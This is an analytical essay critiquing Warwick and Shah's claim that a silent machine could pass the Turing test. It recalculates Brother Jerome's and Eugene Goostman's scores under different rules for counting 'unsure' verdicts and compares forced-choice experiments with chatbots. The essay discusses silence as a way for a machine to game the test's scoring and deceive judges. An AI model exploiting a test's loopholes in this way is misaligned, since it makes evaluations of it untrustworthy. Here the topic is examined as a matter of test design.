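Turing's interrogator has two answers to choose from at the end of the game, "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. Warwick and Shah's score sheet adds a third option. It made sense with the control pairs at Reading and Bletchley Park, but a judge at the Royal Society could always have given one of Turing's two answers.

Shah (2017) recalled on her blog that she had sent many emails pleading for the 2014 tests not to use the "unsure" score, and felt the media backlash had proved her right. The paper on silence, which she co-wrote after those tests, depends on that score.

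Warwick and Shah defend their argument by counting anything other than the right identification as a wrong one. Turing's forecast can be read this way, since a judge who abstains has not made the right identification. But Turing was writing about a game in which the interrogator had to decide, so he had no reason to say how to count an abstention.

Two remarks by Turing that Warwick and Shah quote also count against a silent machine. He said the machine has to pretend to be a man "by answering questions put to it", and that it will pass only if the pretence is reasonably convincing. He also wrote of "satisfactory" and "sustained" answers. Warwick and Shah ask what should happen if the machine takes the Fifth instead, but never explain how a machine that gives no answers could meet either description. Shah's Cambridge Blog article *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016), published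 nine months after the paper, still describes the machine's task as answering any question in a satisfactory and sustained manner.

The comparison with the Fifth Amendment obscures this difficulty. A defendant can risk staying silent because the prosecution has to prove its case, and a jury left in doubt should acquit. In Turing's game, the machine has to convince the jury that it is human, and jurors who have no idea what they are dealing with have not been fooled.

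### Brother Jerome and Goostman under other rules

Warwick and Shah did not always count a judge's doubt in the machine's favour. *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) gave Turing's criterion as deceiving 30% of the judges into believing that they were talking with another human. An unsure judge does not believe this and so would not count towards the 30%, which fits their report that no machine passed at Reading in 2008.

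Under the later rule, Brother Jerome scores above the 30% mark. Warwick and Shah write that it would be churlish to say it had passed, although by a rigorous reading it had. Yet *Can machines think?* describes Eugene Goostman's 33% in 2014 as the first time in their studies that a machine had broken the 30% barrier. Brother Jerome had broken it six years earlier under the same rule by which Goostman passed.

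Brother Jerome's score under other rules depends on its remaining eight verdicts, which the paper does not give. Shah's thesis counts five deceptions. If all five were outright "human" verdicts and Elbot received three of them, as TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award* reported, then Brother Jerome received at most two.

One news report does not fit these figures. According to IT Pro's *Boffins near to perfecting human/robot communication*, every machine fooled at least one person, which would mean at least seven deceptions. The university may have used a looser standard when it announced the results, perhaps counting judges who were unsure.

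The table gives Brother Jerome's score for the lowest and highest number of "human" verdicts it could have had on Shah's count.

| Scoring rule | Tests counted | Score with no "human" verdicts | Score with two "human" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsure" counts for the machine | 12 | 33% | 50% |
| Only "human" counts for the machine | 12 | 0% | 17% |
| The one wholly silent printed test is void | 11 | 27% | 45% |
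| All three printed tests are void | 9 | 11% | 33% |
| Judges must choose | 12 | 0% to 33% | 17% to 50% |

The column with no "human" verdicts is more likely, because Warwick and Shah mention only the four unsure judges when they say that the machine exceeded 30%. In that column, the machine passes under their rule but fails if even one silent test is voided. If only "human" verdicts count, it fails in both columns. The fourth "unsure" conversation was not printed and may also have been silent, so the rows with void tests allow for both possibilities.

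Brother Jerome's result under a forced choice is impossible to calculate because the paper does not report how the unsure judges marked the person in the other message box. If each of the four unsure judges had tossed a coin, and no other judge had marked the machine as human, it would have needed all four tosses to come out in its favour, a chance of one in 16.

Goostman's results allow a better estimate, since Warwick and Shah give enough of the verdicts on the people it competed against. Suppose that the disputed verdict was "human", as *Can machines think?* records, and that each judge had been obliged to name one party as the human and the other as the machine:

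- Three judges would probably have chosen Goostman as the human. Two had marked it as human and the person as a machine, and one was unsure about it but had marked the person as a machine.
- Twenty would probably have identified both parties correctly. Eighteen had marked Goostman as a machine without also marking the person as one, and two were unsure about Goostman but had recognised the person.
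- Seven could have gone either way. Four had marked both parties as human, two had marked both as machines, and one was unsure about both.

Goostman's score would then be between three and ten out of 30, or 10% to 33%. If the seven undecided judges had guessed at random, it would have averaged about 22%, and its chance of reaching 30% would again have been one in 16. Goostman would therefore probably not have passed if the judges had been forced to choose, although it conversed far more than Brother Jerome did.

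### Working out which party is the machine

A judge who knows that one hidden party is human and the other is a machine can identify a silent machine by recognising the human. Warwick and Shah accept this and say it is the only thing that works against the strategy. They reply that judges often decide about a machine from its own performance, and sometimes mistake hidden humans for machines.

Among the silent conversations, only Cleverbot's supports the first answer, since the control pairs at Reading made the deduction unsafe for Brother Jerome's judges.

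Goostman's tests provide more support, though Warwick and Shah do not cite them for this point. Their discussion implies that 23 judges marked the person beside Goostman as human. Six of these judges did not mark Goostman as a machine. So a fair number of judges do ignore the deduction, at least when the score sheet allows inconsistent verdicts.

Their other answer is weaker. A judge who mistakes the person for a machine would conclude, by the same deduction, that the silent party is human. But only five of the 30 judges (17%) in Goostman's tests made this mistake, so a silent machine that relied on it alone would fall well short of 30%. The mistake might also be rarer with a silent machine, because the judge could spend all five minutes questioning the person.

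Silence itself also suggests a machine if the human has to help the interrogator, as in Turing's original game, because someone trying to help is unlikely to type nothing for five minutes. It is weaker evidence in Warwick and Shah's tests, where the volunteers only had to be themselves.

Warwick and Shah say their argument applies equally to the one-to-one test. It is in fact stronger there, because the judge has no second party to draw inferences from. But all four of their real examples come from paired tests.

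### Repairs that Warwick and Shah reject

Warwick and Shah consider declaring a conversation void if either party is silent for more than 15 or 20 seconds, but they see several problems with this. The limit would have to apply to humans too, who would need to be told to reply quickly. People who follow such instructions behave more mechanically and are easier to imitate. Turing also set no time limit for replies, and a machine could get round one by typing letters and deleting them, or by sending a full stop.

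The transcripts in *Can machines think?* support their worry about humans. In the ten printed tests, the hidden humans took more than 20 seconds over 21 of their 38 replies, and each of them did so at least once, while Goostman did so once in 58 replies. A 20-second limit on finished messages would have voided all ten human conversations and only one of the machine's. Warwick and Shah suggest timing key presses instead, which would spare people who were still typing but not those who stopped to think.

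They also object that voiding silent conversations is unscientific, because researchers cannot discard results they dislike. This is a good objection to discarding tests after seeing the verdicts, but it has less force against a rule, fixed in advance, that excludes technical failures. Temtsin and colleagues excluded trials in which their chatbot stopped responding because of server trouble. Voiding tests for deliberate silence is harder to justify, because a machine could then get any conversation that was going badly voided by falling silent.

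The last fix they consider is to record every silent conversation automatically as "unsure", but they would rather let the judge decide. A more basic problem is that "unsure" counts in the machine's favour under their rule, so a silent machine would score 100%. They do not consider the opposite fix, counting a machine's failure to answer as a failure to pass. That would still let the humans reply at their own pace, and it fits Turing's demand for answers.

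Press coverage in 2016 left out most of these difficulties. Cosmos' *Computers 'cheat' the Turing test by staying silent* presented "unsure" as one of the answers in Turing's own game, and three "human" or "unsure" verdicts out of ten as his pass mark, so readers could not tell that the argument depended on a disputed scoring rule. The article also described the time limit as the pair's suggested workaround without reporting that they reject it, and did not mention that a judge might identify the machine by recognising the human.

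### Would a forced choice close the gap?

Warwick and Shah do not discuss requiring the judge to choose. In a paired test, this would remove most of the advantage of silence, because a judge who had to call one party human would usually pick the one who had been talking. In a one-to-one test, it would not be enough, because a judge with no replies to assess would have to guess, and the silent machine would reach the 30% mark if only three judges in ten guessed "human".

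Temtsin and colleagues used a forced choice when they tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, each judge chatted with a person on one laptop and with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on another. The judge then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The games had no time limit and lasted 14 minutes on average. The judges were right in 36 of 37 games.

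Silence would have helped a machine little in this set-up. The judge could not send a party another message until it replied, so a silent machine would have stopped its side of the conversation while the person kept talking. The judge would then have had to label both laptops.

The result is far from the 73% that GPT-4.5 achieved in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, which also forced a choice. The time limit may explain part of the gap, but the models and their instructions differed too. Temtsin and colleagues told their models to write formally and seldom end a reply with a question, which ruled out Goostman's main tactic. They found no significant link between a game's length and whether the verdict was correct. But the judges decided when to stop, and only four of the 74 games (a total that includes those with a man and a woman) lasted five minutes or less, so the finding is weak evidence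 about the effect of a five-minute limit.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, made a closer comparison by testing one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two formats with the same instructions to pose as a human. In a two-minute chat with the model alone, 18 of 41 participants (44%) identified it correctly. In a five-minute test beside a person, with a bonus for both humans if the judge was right, 22 of 31 (71%) did. By Warwick and Shah's 30% mark, the model passes easily in the short format and narrowly fails in the longer one, where one more mistaken judge would have taken it past the mark. Because the length, the pairing and the bonus all changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.
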